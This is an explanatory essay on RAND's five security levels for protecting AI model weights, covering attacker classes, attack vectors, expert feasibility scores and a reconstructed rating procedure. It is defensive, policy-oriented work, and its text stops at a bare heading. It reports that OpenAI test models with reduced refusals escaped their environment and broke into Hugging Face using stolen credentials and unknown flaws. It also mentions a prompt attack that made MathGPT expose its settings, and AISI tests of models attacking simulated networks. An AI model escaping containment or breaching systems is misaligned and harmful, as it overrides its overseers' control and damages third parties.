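# Assessing an AI developer's security against the RAND levels for protecting model weights

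## Model weights and the five RAND security levels

A large AI model, as stored on a computer, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. After training, the model produces each answer by doing arithmetic on the user's input with the weights. Nearly everything the model can do depends on them, and anyone who can read the file containing them can copy it.

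*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to protect that file. It proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level can likely stop.

### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, as well as the cost of the data and research behind it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the weights, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and computing power to run the model. Running it is cheap, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) by RAND's estimate. The architecture contains much less information than the weights and is known to many more people,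 and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

These prices are from 2024, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about research know-how, still describes a stolen weight file as "immediate, deployable capability" because the holder can run it, retrain it and profit from it without doing any research. The holder does need suitable hardware, since a model that takes up terabytes will not run on an ordinary laptop. A thief without the hardware could still sell the file or post it online for people who have it.

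The size of the file also helps the defender, because terabytes are harder to move unnoticed than a page of design notes. Most people who work with a model also never need to read its weights directly. These are partly why RAND focused on weights rather than a developer's other secrets.

### Why the theft concerns other people

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can see how people use the model and cut off their access. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives a 2026 example in which Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because Claude runs on a system it oversees, but it would have no such oversight of a stolen copy running on private hardware.

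The model's own refusals don't solve the problem either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards sit in the weights themselves, so a thief can remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. There is now some evidence of what such a version might do to outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced refusals on hacking tasks had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws. Nobody had stolen those models, so OpenAI could investigate and tighten its controls, but people running a stolen model might not want to do either.

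According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights pose similar risks to open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download. But closed models are on average more capable, and a thief faces none of the commercial or legal pressure that pushes a legitimate developer towards caution.

The harm from a theft of model weights depends on the model. A theft adds little if comparable capabilities are already free to download. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights also help defenders, though they conceded "real and distinct risks". RAND takes no position on which models need protection or how much, but it says that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it.

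Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The two statements are compatible if leaks are counted separately from thefts. The small number of public cases is also less reassuring than it seems, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

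### Where the levels come from

RAND announced the report in its newsletter on 30 May 2024, under the title *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott wrote the report. All were at RAND except Lahav, who was at the company Pattern Labs.

Apart from published literature, RAND's main source was interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, and two specialised in threats from employees. Another 14 were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security roles, and the last four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies before. So more than half of the interviewees were current or former staff of the kind of company the levels describe. They know how these systems run, which an outsider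 would struggle to learn, but they may also have a view on how much inconvenience is reasonable. The experts disagreed, sometimes sharply, and RAND warns that they didn't necessarily all support each recommendation in the report.

RAND's levels were meant to give developers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Each developer had its own view of who might attack and what counted as good security, even though theft could hurt people outside the company. By 2023, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to publish policies that promised stronger safety measures for more capable models. These policies often specified which attackers a model should be safe from but gave no concrete plan for achieving that protection, and policymakers could not easily tell what the promised measures would stop. RAND's levels name each degree of protection and pair it with a level benchmark, which is a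 list of the controls that RAND's experts judged to be roughly the minimum.

RAND calls these benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They are meant to inform a security team's decisions, and the team may reach the same goal by other means. A developer's claim to have reached SL3 is therefore its own judgement, or that of whoever assessed it, rather than a certification by RAND.

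RAND's terms have spread anyway, but they are sometimes used loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", by which the developer means RAND's goals and principles, not the benchmarks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research know-how. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites RAND's report but is a separate document.

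### Five classes of attacker, five levels

RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and then defined each security level as protection against the class with the same number. In the table, "infrastructure" means the servers, tools and malicious software attackers have ready before they begin.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Matching level: a system that … |
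|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional security expertise; several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security; several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, meaning moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
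| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals; several months. Or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million (much less for an insider) | Major infrastructure, no access. An insider has significant access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and specialists in physical operations; a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
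| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge; years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, and state resources as in OC4 | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |

The classes grade operations, so the same attacker can fall into several of them. A capable hacker group belongs in OC2 when it attacks thousands of companies hoping to breach any of them, and may belong in OC3 when it spends months on one target. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer therefore has to judge both who a given attacker is and how badly it wants the model.

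Each class includes the capacities of those below it. The classes divide a continuum into uneven steps. The budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The budget covers only the operation in question. A state that has spent years building tools and access can reuse them at little extra cost, so an intelligence agency can do much more with $10 million than a newcomer can.

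Unlike the other categories, OC3 combines two different kinds of attacker: a criminal gang with a million dollars and a disgruntled researcher who has no budget but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures overlap only in part. Because insiders fall under OC3, SL2 does not imply protection against them, and RAND names them among the biggest risks for a system at that level.

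### Six security terms

- An encryption key is a secret piece of data that turns scrambled information back into readable form.
- Multifactor authentication is a login that demands at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical security key.
- A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed, so no update protects against it.
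- A red team is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with its permission, imitating a real adversary, to find the weak points.
- An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, or whose access an outsider has taken over.
- Exfiltration means moving data, here the weights, out of the developer's control.

Attacker classes differ in their access to zero-days. RAND gives market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each, so the cheapest could use up an OC2 attacker's whole budget. Some states have a steady supply, and defences that would hold against an attacker with two zero-days may fail against an attacker with fifty.

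### Nine kinds of attack

An attack vector is one distinct way of getting closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories. Most are not specific to AI, and the examples below come mainly from ordinary companies. Nearly all of the examples are real cases that RAND cites.

- Running unauthorised code: the breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, which an update had fixed more than two years earlier.
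- Compromising existing credentials: hackers got into Dropbox in 2012 with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn.
- Undermining the access control system itself: in 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, produced false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.
- Bypassing the primary security system altogether: a Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick in the street with unencrypted security plans on it.
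- AI-specific attacks: someone typed a prompt into MathGPT, an application that turned maths questions into program code, and got it to write code that exposed the application's internal settings.
- Nontrivial access to data or networks: researchers showed in 2023 that a phone's microphone can, in some circumstances, pick up a password from the sound of the keys.
- Unauthorised physical access to systems: attackers posing as night cleaners put devices that record typing on computers at a bank in London.
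- Supply chain attacks: thieves reached customer data at the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor.
- Human intelligence: a stranger pays an employee to "try out" a new demo product, and the employee never learns who is behind the offer.

The evidence is stronger for some attack vectors than for others. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. The AI-specific category relies most heavily on what experts expect. One vector in that category is working out the weights from a model's answers to many questions, which experts rated anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. RAND also assumes that capable states have methods that are not on the list.

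RAND's experts estimated how feasible each attack vector is for each class of attacker, and those estimates helped determine which controls went into each level. The categories also matter to a developer because they are often separate routes to the same file. Blocking malicious code does not stop an attacker from bribing an engineer or entering an unlocked server room. If a researcher has left a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine, a thief can take that copy, however well the main one is protected.

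## What a security level claims, and how controls were assigned to it

A developer that says it has reached SL3 could mean that its system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, which is how RAND defines the level, or that it has put in place every control on the SL3 benchmark. The second claim is much easier to check because it is about what the company has installed, whereas the first is a prediction about what would happen in an attack.

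A system can meet a security level's definition without meeting its benchmark. Suppose a small laboratory keeps the only copy of its weights on a computer with no network connection, in a locked and guarded room, and lets nobody plug in outside devices. A lone professional hacker (OC2) would probably fail to steal the weights, so the laboratory arguably meets the definition of SL2. But the SL2 benchmark also requires a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting software flaws, and training that makes the model harder to manipulate with hostile prompts. A laboratory without these fails the benchmark, although neither would do much to protect a machine that outsiders can't reach.

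A company could also install every control in the SL3 benchmark and still lose its weights to an insider. For example, the benchmark includes multiparty authorisation, a rule that more than one person must approve a sensitive action, but this may not stop a researcher whose colleague approves requests out of habit.

General security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. RAND instead paired each level's definition with a fixed list of controls. This makes developers' efforts easier to compare, but a security team may work through the list and neglect threats specific to its own systems. A few missing controls may not matter, but a system that falls short in every area probably doesn't protect against the attackers in that level's definition.

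The levels for weights describe the security an organisation will likely require if it wants to protect them against a given class of attacker. Neither the definition nor the benchmark specifies which level a developer needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their parallel scale for research know-how in the same way, calling it conditional rather than prescriptive.

### From attack scores to a list of controls

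To assign controls to levels, RAND started with its experts' scores for how feasible each of the 38 attack vectors is for each attacker class. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent.

The experts scored each attack as a single operation against an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. If an attack targets a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the company had that defence. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker reach the weights, even if other steps remain. Running malicious code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk. When a class includes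 different kinds of attacker, as OC3 does, the score is for whichever member is best at that attack.

The percentage bands make the scores look more precise than they are. RAND showed experts tentative scores, collected their objections, and then held workshops where they could argue in person. It encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so each final score is an approximate centre of opinion, not an arithmetic average. RAND set an opinion aside only if evidence directly contradicted it, for example if an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

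A control against a given attack goes into the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that attack. The table applies this rule to five attacks, one for each level.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws for which an update exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
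| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

The experts thought that an amateur or a lone professional had at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding through bribery, so the rule requires no defence against it at SL1 or SL2. At OC3 the score rises to 4, which puts the defences in SL3. The SL3 benchmark therefore includes an insider threat programme, an organised effort to spot and stop employees who misuse their access.

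The scores for bribery at OC1 and OC2 may be too low, though. RAND's description of human intelligence includes getting a local criminal to offer someone $1,000 for a favour, which even an amateur could afford. RAND also notes that the person paying can lie about who they are and what they want. If the OC2 score were one point higher, the rule would require defences against bribery at SL2, which currently leaves out insiders.

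Placing a job candidate means training someone to get hired into a sensitive role. This is slow and expensive, but many companies select staff by similar criteria, so an intelligence agency can have an agent it trained years earlier apply to whichever company it now wants to infiltrate. The experts gave OC3 a score of 1 and OC4 a score of 3, so the defences start at the SL4 benchmark, which adds a more advanced insider threat programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

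The rule puts ten of the 38 attack vectors in SL1, five in SL2, fourteen in SL3, eight in SL4 and one in SL5. (By this count, nine attacks are feasible only for OC4 or OC5, while RAND's text gives eight.) SL3 therefore adds the most attack vectors, and it is the first level at which a developer has to deal with bribery, extortion, wiretaps and intruders in the building.

SL5's only new attack is a military takeover, but its benchmark adds a completely isolated network, mathematical checks of key hardware and eight independent security layers. Those controls can't all have come from one row of the table. The rule only determines where defences against an attack begin, not how much stronger they should become as the attacker improves. Direct access to zero-days at scale, for instance, scores 2 at OC3, 4 at OC4 and 5 at OC5. To decide how much to strengthen the defences, RAND repeatedly consulted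 the experts, who also considered how controls interact and what happens when some fail.

That consultation sometimes produced results that are hard to derive from the scores. Leaving an infected USB stick where an employee will find it scores 2 even for amateurs, so by the rule the defences should start at SL1. The summary of the SL1 benchmark includes general protections that may help, such as basic staff training and commercial software that protects individual devices, but an explicit ban on unauthorised devices appears only at SL4. Nobody can therefore recompute the benchmarks from the table of scores, though the discrepancy isn't necessarily a mistake.

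A more serious limit is that the scores describe attacks on a company at SL1. The experts didn't score the same attacks again with the SL3 or SL4 controls in place. So the scores give a reason to have some defence against bribery at SL3, but they don't show that the SL3 defences make its chance of success acceptably low. The claim that a company with these controls can likely thwart these attackers rests on the experts' overall judgement.

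### One operation or many

A score of 1 can also look more reassuring than it should. It covers any chance of success up to 20 percent, and the assignment rule treats that whole range as infeasible. If ten attackers independently try an attack that has a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89 percent. Even with a 5 percent chance per attempt, ten attempts give about a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

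RAND assigned controls using the score for a single operation, although it warns that many attempts raise the overall likelihood of success. This matters most for the lower attacker classes, because amateurs and opportunists far outnumber intelligence agencies.

The 89 percent figure depends on the attempts being independent, and often they won't be. If the 20 percent reflects doubt about whether the company has a particular flaw, then ten attackers looking for that flaw will all succeed or all fail, and the chance of a breach stays at 20 percent. A failed attempt may also alert the defenders and make the next one harder. And a success in this sense is usually only one step toward stealing the weights. If a theft requires two independent steps that each have a 20 percent chance of success, a single operation has only a 4 percent chance of completing both.

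Similarly, RAND's definitions of the levels don't specify a time period or a number of attempts, so a developer has to supply both if it wants its rating to mean something definite. An SL4 system only has to thwart "most" OC4 operations, so one that stops nine out of ten would seem to qualify. But if it faced ten such independent operations, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

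### Where the experts agreed and where they split

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They differed over the details of SL3, which some wanted slightly stricter and others slightly looser, and some wanted to add or remove a few measures. RAND reports deeper disagreements at SL4 and SL5 about what it takes to stop a state. Some experts thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation.

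Opinions on the feasibility scores also differed less for OC1 to OC3 than for OC4 and OC5, and less for ordinary hacking than for spying, physical break-ins and attacks through suppliers. Bribery and candidate placement are among the attacks that drew more disagreement, so the derivations above rely on some of the less settled scores.

RAND doesn't give the arguments of the experts at either extreme, but the rest of its material supports a reasonable case for each.

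Someone who thinks SL3 is enough could argue that 29 of the 38 attack vectors already call for defences by that level, and that the remaining nine include armed break-ins and military takeovers, which a company might fairly leave to the police and the army. The SL3 benchmark also assumes that attackers may be insiders, may have zero-days, and may know the system better than the people who built it. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. For example, some experts thought that limiting how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to such work. If the second group is right, a developer could badly disrupt its work to reach SL4 and gain little security.

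Some of the remaining nine attacks are fairly ordinary, which weakens this case. Placing a job candidate, gaining leverage over the company through an investor, and defeating electronic locks or cameras all score 5 for OC5. These scores assume a target at SL1, and the SL3 controls would presumably make all three attacks harder. But it would be surprising if the controls made the attacks unlikely to work for an operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

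In support of the opposite view, American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme both suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Isolating a network does not fully protect it either. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be cut off from the internet had about 300 unintended communication events a year, and a capable attacker could exploit any of them. At SL5 the weights are kept on an isolated network except when the model is in production, and a commercial model is in production most of the time. RAND says that SL5 is not currently achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

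In an online debate about the levels, someone with experience of formal security work said that state-proof security doesn't exist. They argued that documents defining security levels tend to treat security as the enforcement of a policy, and that even perfect enforcement doesn't help if the policy has gaps. They also thought that the SL5 list left out standard espionage techniques, and that organisations would never accept the isolation and supplier requirements but would adopt a weaker substitute and call it equivalent.

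The other person replied that "state-proof" was only meant to describe good odds: a state that made the theft one of its top three cyber operations of the year would still fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years. The sceptic had first taken "top priority" to mean a priority of the whole state, alongside its survival, and accepted that a top-three cyber operation was a lesser threat. But the sceptic still didn't think anyone could reasonably expect to protect a file in use against such an operation for two years.

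The reply answers the claim that state-proof security is impossible in principle, because RAND defined SL5 by what is plausible and never promised certainty. The 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps the word "plausibly". The remaining disagreement is about a probability, and very little public data exists to settle it. The prediction about weak substitutes could be right even if the full SL5 list works, and it is a good reason to ask what a developer means when it claims to have an "equivalent" control.

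Higher ratings are therefore weaker evidence that a developer's controls suit the attackers in question. At SL2, most experts would agree that the listed controls are about right. A developer with every control on the SL4 list has certainly made theft harder, but experts disagree about whether those controls are far more than it needs or far too few.

### Whether the 2024 scores still hold

The scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND marked seven attacks that it thought could change very rapidly: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking, and all five AI-specific attacks. It didn't mark finding zero-days or gaining wider access to a network after an initial foothold. AI models have since become much better at both.

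The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take humans about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of a set of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

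OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close, finishing the same simulation in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, the difference between two successes and three could easily be chance. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported later tests in which GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Mythos Preview also solved "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The higher Mythos figures come from a newer version of the model, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. The earlier version was about level with GPT-5.5.

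In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even this faster trend, though it is unclear whether they mark the start of a new trend.

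These results are much weaker evidence about well-protected companies. AISI gave the models access to the network and told them to attack it. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has gained access, but AISI can't say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The Decoder notes the same limits for GPT-5.5. The models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that AI can breach a real company too, but those models were running inside OpenAI, with resources that no amateur has.

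The results still matter for OC1 and OC2. An OC2 attacker can easily do twenty hours of skilled work in several weeks, but that is a lot for an amateur with limited expertise and a few days. An amateur who can get such a model to cooperate could now have it do much of that work. Each attempt would also take less effort, so the cumulative chance of success over repeated attempts would matter more.

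Amateurs currently score 1 for finding and exploiting individual zero-days, so under the assignment rule the defences start at SL2. If AI raised their chance of success above 20 percent, the score would become 2 and the defences would move down to SL1. Alternatively, one could keep the scores and say that an amateur with a capable model is now an OC2 attacker, since RAND defines the classes by what an operation is roughly comparable to. SL1 would then still protect against OC1, but fewer of the people likely to attack would belong to OC1. Either way, a system that only meets SL1 would be less safe than it was in 2024.

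The case for revising the higher classes is weaker. A simulated network attack is no evidence that AI has made it easier to bribe an engineer, get a spy hired or enter a guarded building, and a criminal gang already had people who could do the 20 hours of work. In response, AISI recommends controls such as prompt software updates, strong access controls and thorough logging, and the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks already include versions of all three. A developer relying on either level should redo the OC1 and OC2 scores for hacking attacks to account for current AI models, and treat any of these basic controls it has postponed as more urgent than the 2024 scores imply.

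## How to decide which level a system meets

RAND says developers can assess whether they "roughly meet the threshold" of a level, but it doesn't publish a procedure for doing so. It calls judging real systems "a challenging and even controversial task" because systems differ, experts disagree and the field keeps changing.

The procedure below is reconstructed from RAND's lists and advice. It aims to find the attained level, which is the highest level where a system meets that level's requirements and those of every level below it.

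| Step | What comes from RAND | What is reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every copy of the weights | From SL2 up, the storage rules apply to all copies, and the developer must block or search for stray ones | Doing this before anything else |
| 2. Sort the copies by environment | The five environments | Rating each environment separately |
| 3. Mark each control | The lists of controls, and the advice that a different control may achieve the same goal | The five marks |
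| 4. Check the result against the attack categories | The nine categories, and the warning that they are often separate routes to the weights | Going through them for each environment |
| 5. Report the level and the profile behind it | The definitions, and the rule that each level includes all lower ones | Taking the lowest result as the attained level |

### Listing the copies

An assessor should start by finding every copy of the weights, because the rating won't cover a copy that nobody knew existed. Training saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights partway through, and companies also make backups. A researcher may make a temporary copy and forget about it. RAND treats these less secure copies as a separate attack vector. In one of its examples, a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million people. In another,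 attackers exploited a less secure environment outside Uber's live systems, where the company kept backups containing user data.

Some copies don't look like the original. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a 1-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes, and RAND says that 4-bit versions still perform decently. RAND also warns that if only some parts of a model handle each request, stealing perhaps 25 percent of the weights might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. A search for files of the original size would miss both compressed versions and fragments. The list should therefore include compressed versions, retrained versions and large fragments, as well as the places that hold the decryption keys.

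How complete the list of copies must be depends on the level. SL2 allows untracked copies inside the company's network if each one follows the rules and the developer either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches for such copies. At SL3, the weights may be stored only in a small number of centrally managed locations, and staff can't freely make more copies. A developer that needs weeks to find all its copies is probably not at SL3. The assessor should also ask the people who have handled the weights about other copies, because a network search won't find those on disconnected drives.

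### Sorting them into environments

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model:

- Training: the computers that produce the model.
- Research: the systems on which staff experiment with large trained models, for example by fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose). Research on smaller models doesn't count.
- Internal deployment: the systems through which the developer's own staff use the model.
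- Public API: the service through which customers send requests to the model over the internet. Some also fine-tune it or receive the probabilities behind its answers.
- On-premises deployment: a separate organisation runs the model independently.

RAND has a single list of controls for each level, covering all five environments. Rating the environments separately is still useful because they tend to fail in different ways. A researcher may want to read the weights directly, while an API customer only needs the model's answers.

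On-premises deployment is especially difficult because the security of the customer's copy of the weights depends on the customer's staff and buildings. The SL3 benchmark bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 extends this to third parties in general. A developer that gives customers a readable copy of the weights would therefore struggle to claim SL3. RAND expects on-premises copies at SL5 to run inside sealed devices that answer requests but can't release the weights. In 2024 it knew of no such device.

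Some controls, such as staff training and the size of the security team, apply to the whole company. The assessor can check these once and use the result for every system.

### Marking the controls

RAND's summary tables list 26 controls for SL1. SL2 adds 40, SL3 another 40, SL4 41 and SL5 17. Some entries only tighten an earlier one, such as the deadline for installing software updates, so the totals slightly overstate the work. Even so, a developer that wants to claim SL3 has about 100 controls to check, many of them in several environments.

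Each control gets one of five marks. The examples below use an SL2 control that requires a physical security key for sensitive interactions. Sensitive interactions are direct access to the weights, or to code or settings that can reach the weights or affect their security.

- Met: the system refuses every sensitive interaction without a security key.
- Met by an equivalent: staff use smart cards that resist fake login pages just as well.
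- Partial: employees use security keys, but contractors still log in with codes sent by text message.
- Absent: nobody uses security keys.
- Unproven: a written policy requires security keys, but nobody has checked whether the system enforces it.

A control that is partial, absent or unproven counts as a gap. Unproven controls are included, even though some will turn out to work, because the developer is telling other people which level it has attained, and they have no reason to accept a control that the developer itself hasn't checked.

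The assessor also has to distinguish RAND's required numbers from its examples. SL2 requires encryption of at least 256 bits, but its seven-day limit for updating personal devices is only an example of keeping software "reasonably up to date", so a company that takes eight days shouldn't fail for that reason alone.

### Checking for routes the list missed

A developer can implement every control on a level's list and still leave attackers a way to get the weights. For instance, the SL2 list includes shredding printed documents but has no entry for disposing of old hard drives. RAND notes elsewhere that several companies have thrown away drives without properly destroying the data. The encryption SL2 requires would usually protect the weights on such a drive, but not if someone had saved an unencrypted copy on it.

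To catch cases like this, the assessor goes through the nine attack categories for each of the five environments and asks how an attacker of the relevant class could still get the weights. That makes 45 questions, though many have quick answers. If the assessor finds an open route, the rating should come down even when the list is complete, because the level is defined by whether the system stops attackers.

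The final report gives the level the system meets and the profile behind it: the model and date the rating applies to, the level each environment reaches, every gap, and the reason for accepting each equivalent. Without the profile, a reader who sees "SL1" can't tell whether the developer has one stray copy of the weights or hardly any security.

### Why the weakest route sets the rating

The procedure uses a system's lowest result across the attack categories instead of an average. RAND asserts that the categories are separate routes to the weights and that strength on one route doesn't make up for weakness on another, so a system is only as secure as its weakest route.

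Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of stealing the weights through each of eight categories of attack and a 90 percent chance through the ninth. The attacker can choose the ninth category, so the average of about 14 percent understates the risk.

Attack routes are only partly separate. RAND says that distinct attack vectors "can often" act as independent paths, but many real attacks combine several categories. The LastPass intruders, for example, got onto an employee's home computer, recorded a password and used it to reach sensitive company material. Different routes can also share a step. Most remote thefts end with sending a very large file out over the network, so a strict limit on outgoing data makes several of them harder at once. In that case, strength in one place offsets weakness in another. The assessor should therefore compare whole routes, from the initial break-in to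 the removal of the weights, instead of looking for the weakest single control.

The argument also depends on the attacker being able to find the weak route. An amateur who attacks thousands of companies at random may never learn that a researcher has an extra copy of the weights, but a colleague might know where it is. RAND's experts scored attacks on less secure copies at 2 for OC1 and OC2, 3 for OC3, and 5 for OC4 and OC5. The case for using the minimum is therefore strongest from SL3 upwards. Attackers may miss the weak route at a developer below that level, but it would be odd to give the developer a higher rating for that luck.

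If anything, rating a system by its weakest route overstates its security, because an attacker can try more than one. A developer could reasonably call a route well defended if an attack on it has a 10 percent chance of success. But an attacker who tries nine such routes, with independent chances of success, has a 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61 percent, chance of stealing the weights.

An average would also be hard to use in practice, because someone would have to decide how much each control counts. RAND's experts agreed more about which controls belong in a benchmark than about which ones contribute most to security.

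The main objection to using the minimum is that it is stricter than RAND intended. RAND meant its benchmarks to identify developers with widespread shortfalls, not those missing a single control. A company that never prints anything sensitive loses little security by not shredding paper, but under a literal reading it would fail SL2, just as a company that keeps weights on a laptop would.

This is a good reason not to apply the rule mechanically. If assessors can explain why a missing control opens no route to the weights, they can reasonably record an exception and leave the rating unchanged. The profile should include the explanation so that others can dispute it. But the objection doesn't support averaging, because meeting other controls doesn't close a route that a missing one opens.

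### Equivalents, partial controls and detection

An equivalent control is easy to justify if it blocks the same route against the same class of attacker. For example, SL2 requires weights to be kept on servers, not local devices. Keeping a copy on a desktop computer in a guarded room, with no network connection and its ports disabled, breaks this rule as written. But RAND's options for researchers working with the weights at SL3 include a similar isolated computer, so the assessor could fairly accept the desktop. Extra guards at the data centre would not be equivalent, because they don't protect the copy on the desktop.

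When a control is only partly in place, the assessor should ask what the missing part exposes before looking at the percentage completed. Suppose 290 of 300 employees use security keys. If the other ten can't reach anything sensitive, the gap may be harmless. But if even one of them can copy the weights, the 97 percent coverage hardly matters, because an attacker only has to trick that person.

Detection is the hardest of these cases. A developer with weak barriers might argue that it would notice a theft and stop it. Detection can work when the theft is slow. Copying 1 terabyte over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second takes about two hours and 13 minutes, so a team that responds to alarms within ten minutes could stop the theft before most of the file is copied. The 250-gigabyte version would take only 33 minutes, and an alarm that nobody reads until morning would stop neither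 theft. Detection also does little once a thief has taken a device. The company may be able to disable the device remotely, but only if it connects to the internet before the thief has copied the drive.

RAND accepts detection as a substitute for prevention in at least one case, since it lets a developer at SL2 search for forbidden copies instead of preventing them. From SL3, it also requires independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. Reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security, even if the other layers still work.

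Detection can count as "equivalent" if the developer shows that it would interrupt the theft before the attacker had a useful amount of the weights. Otherwise the weak barrier is still a gap.

### An invented developer

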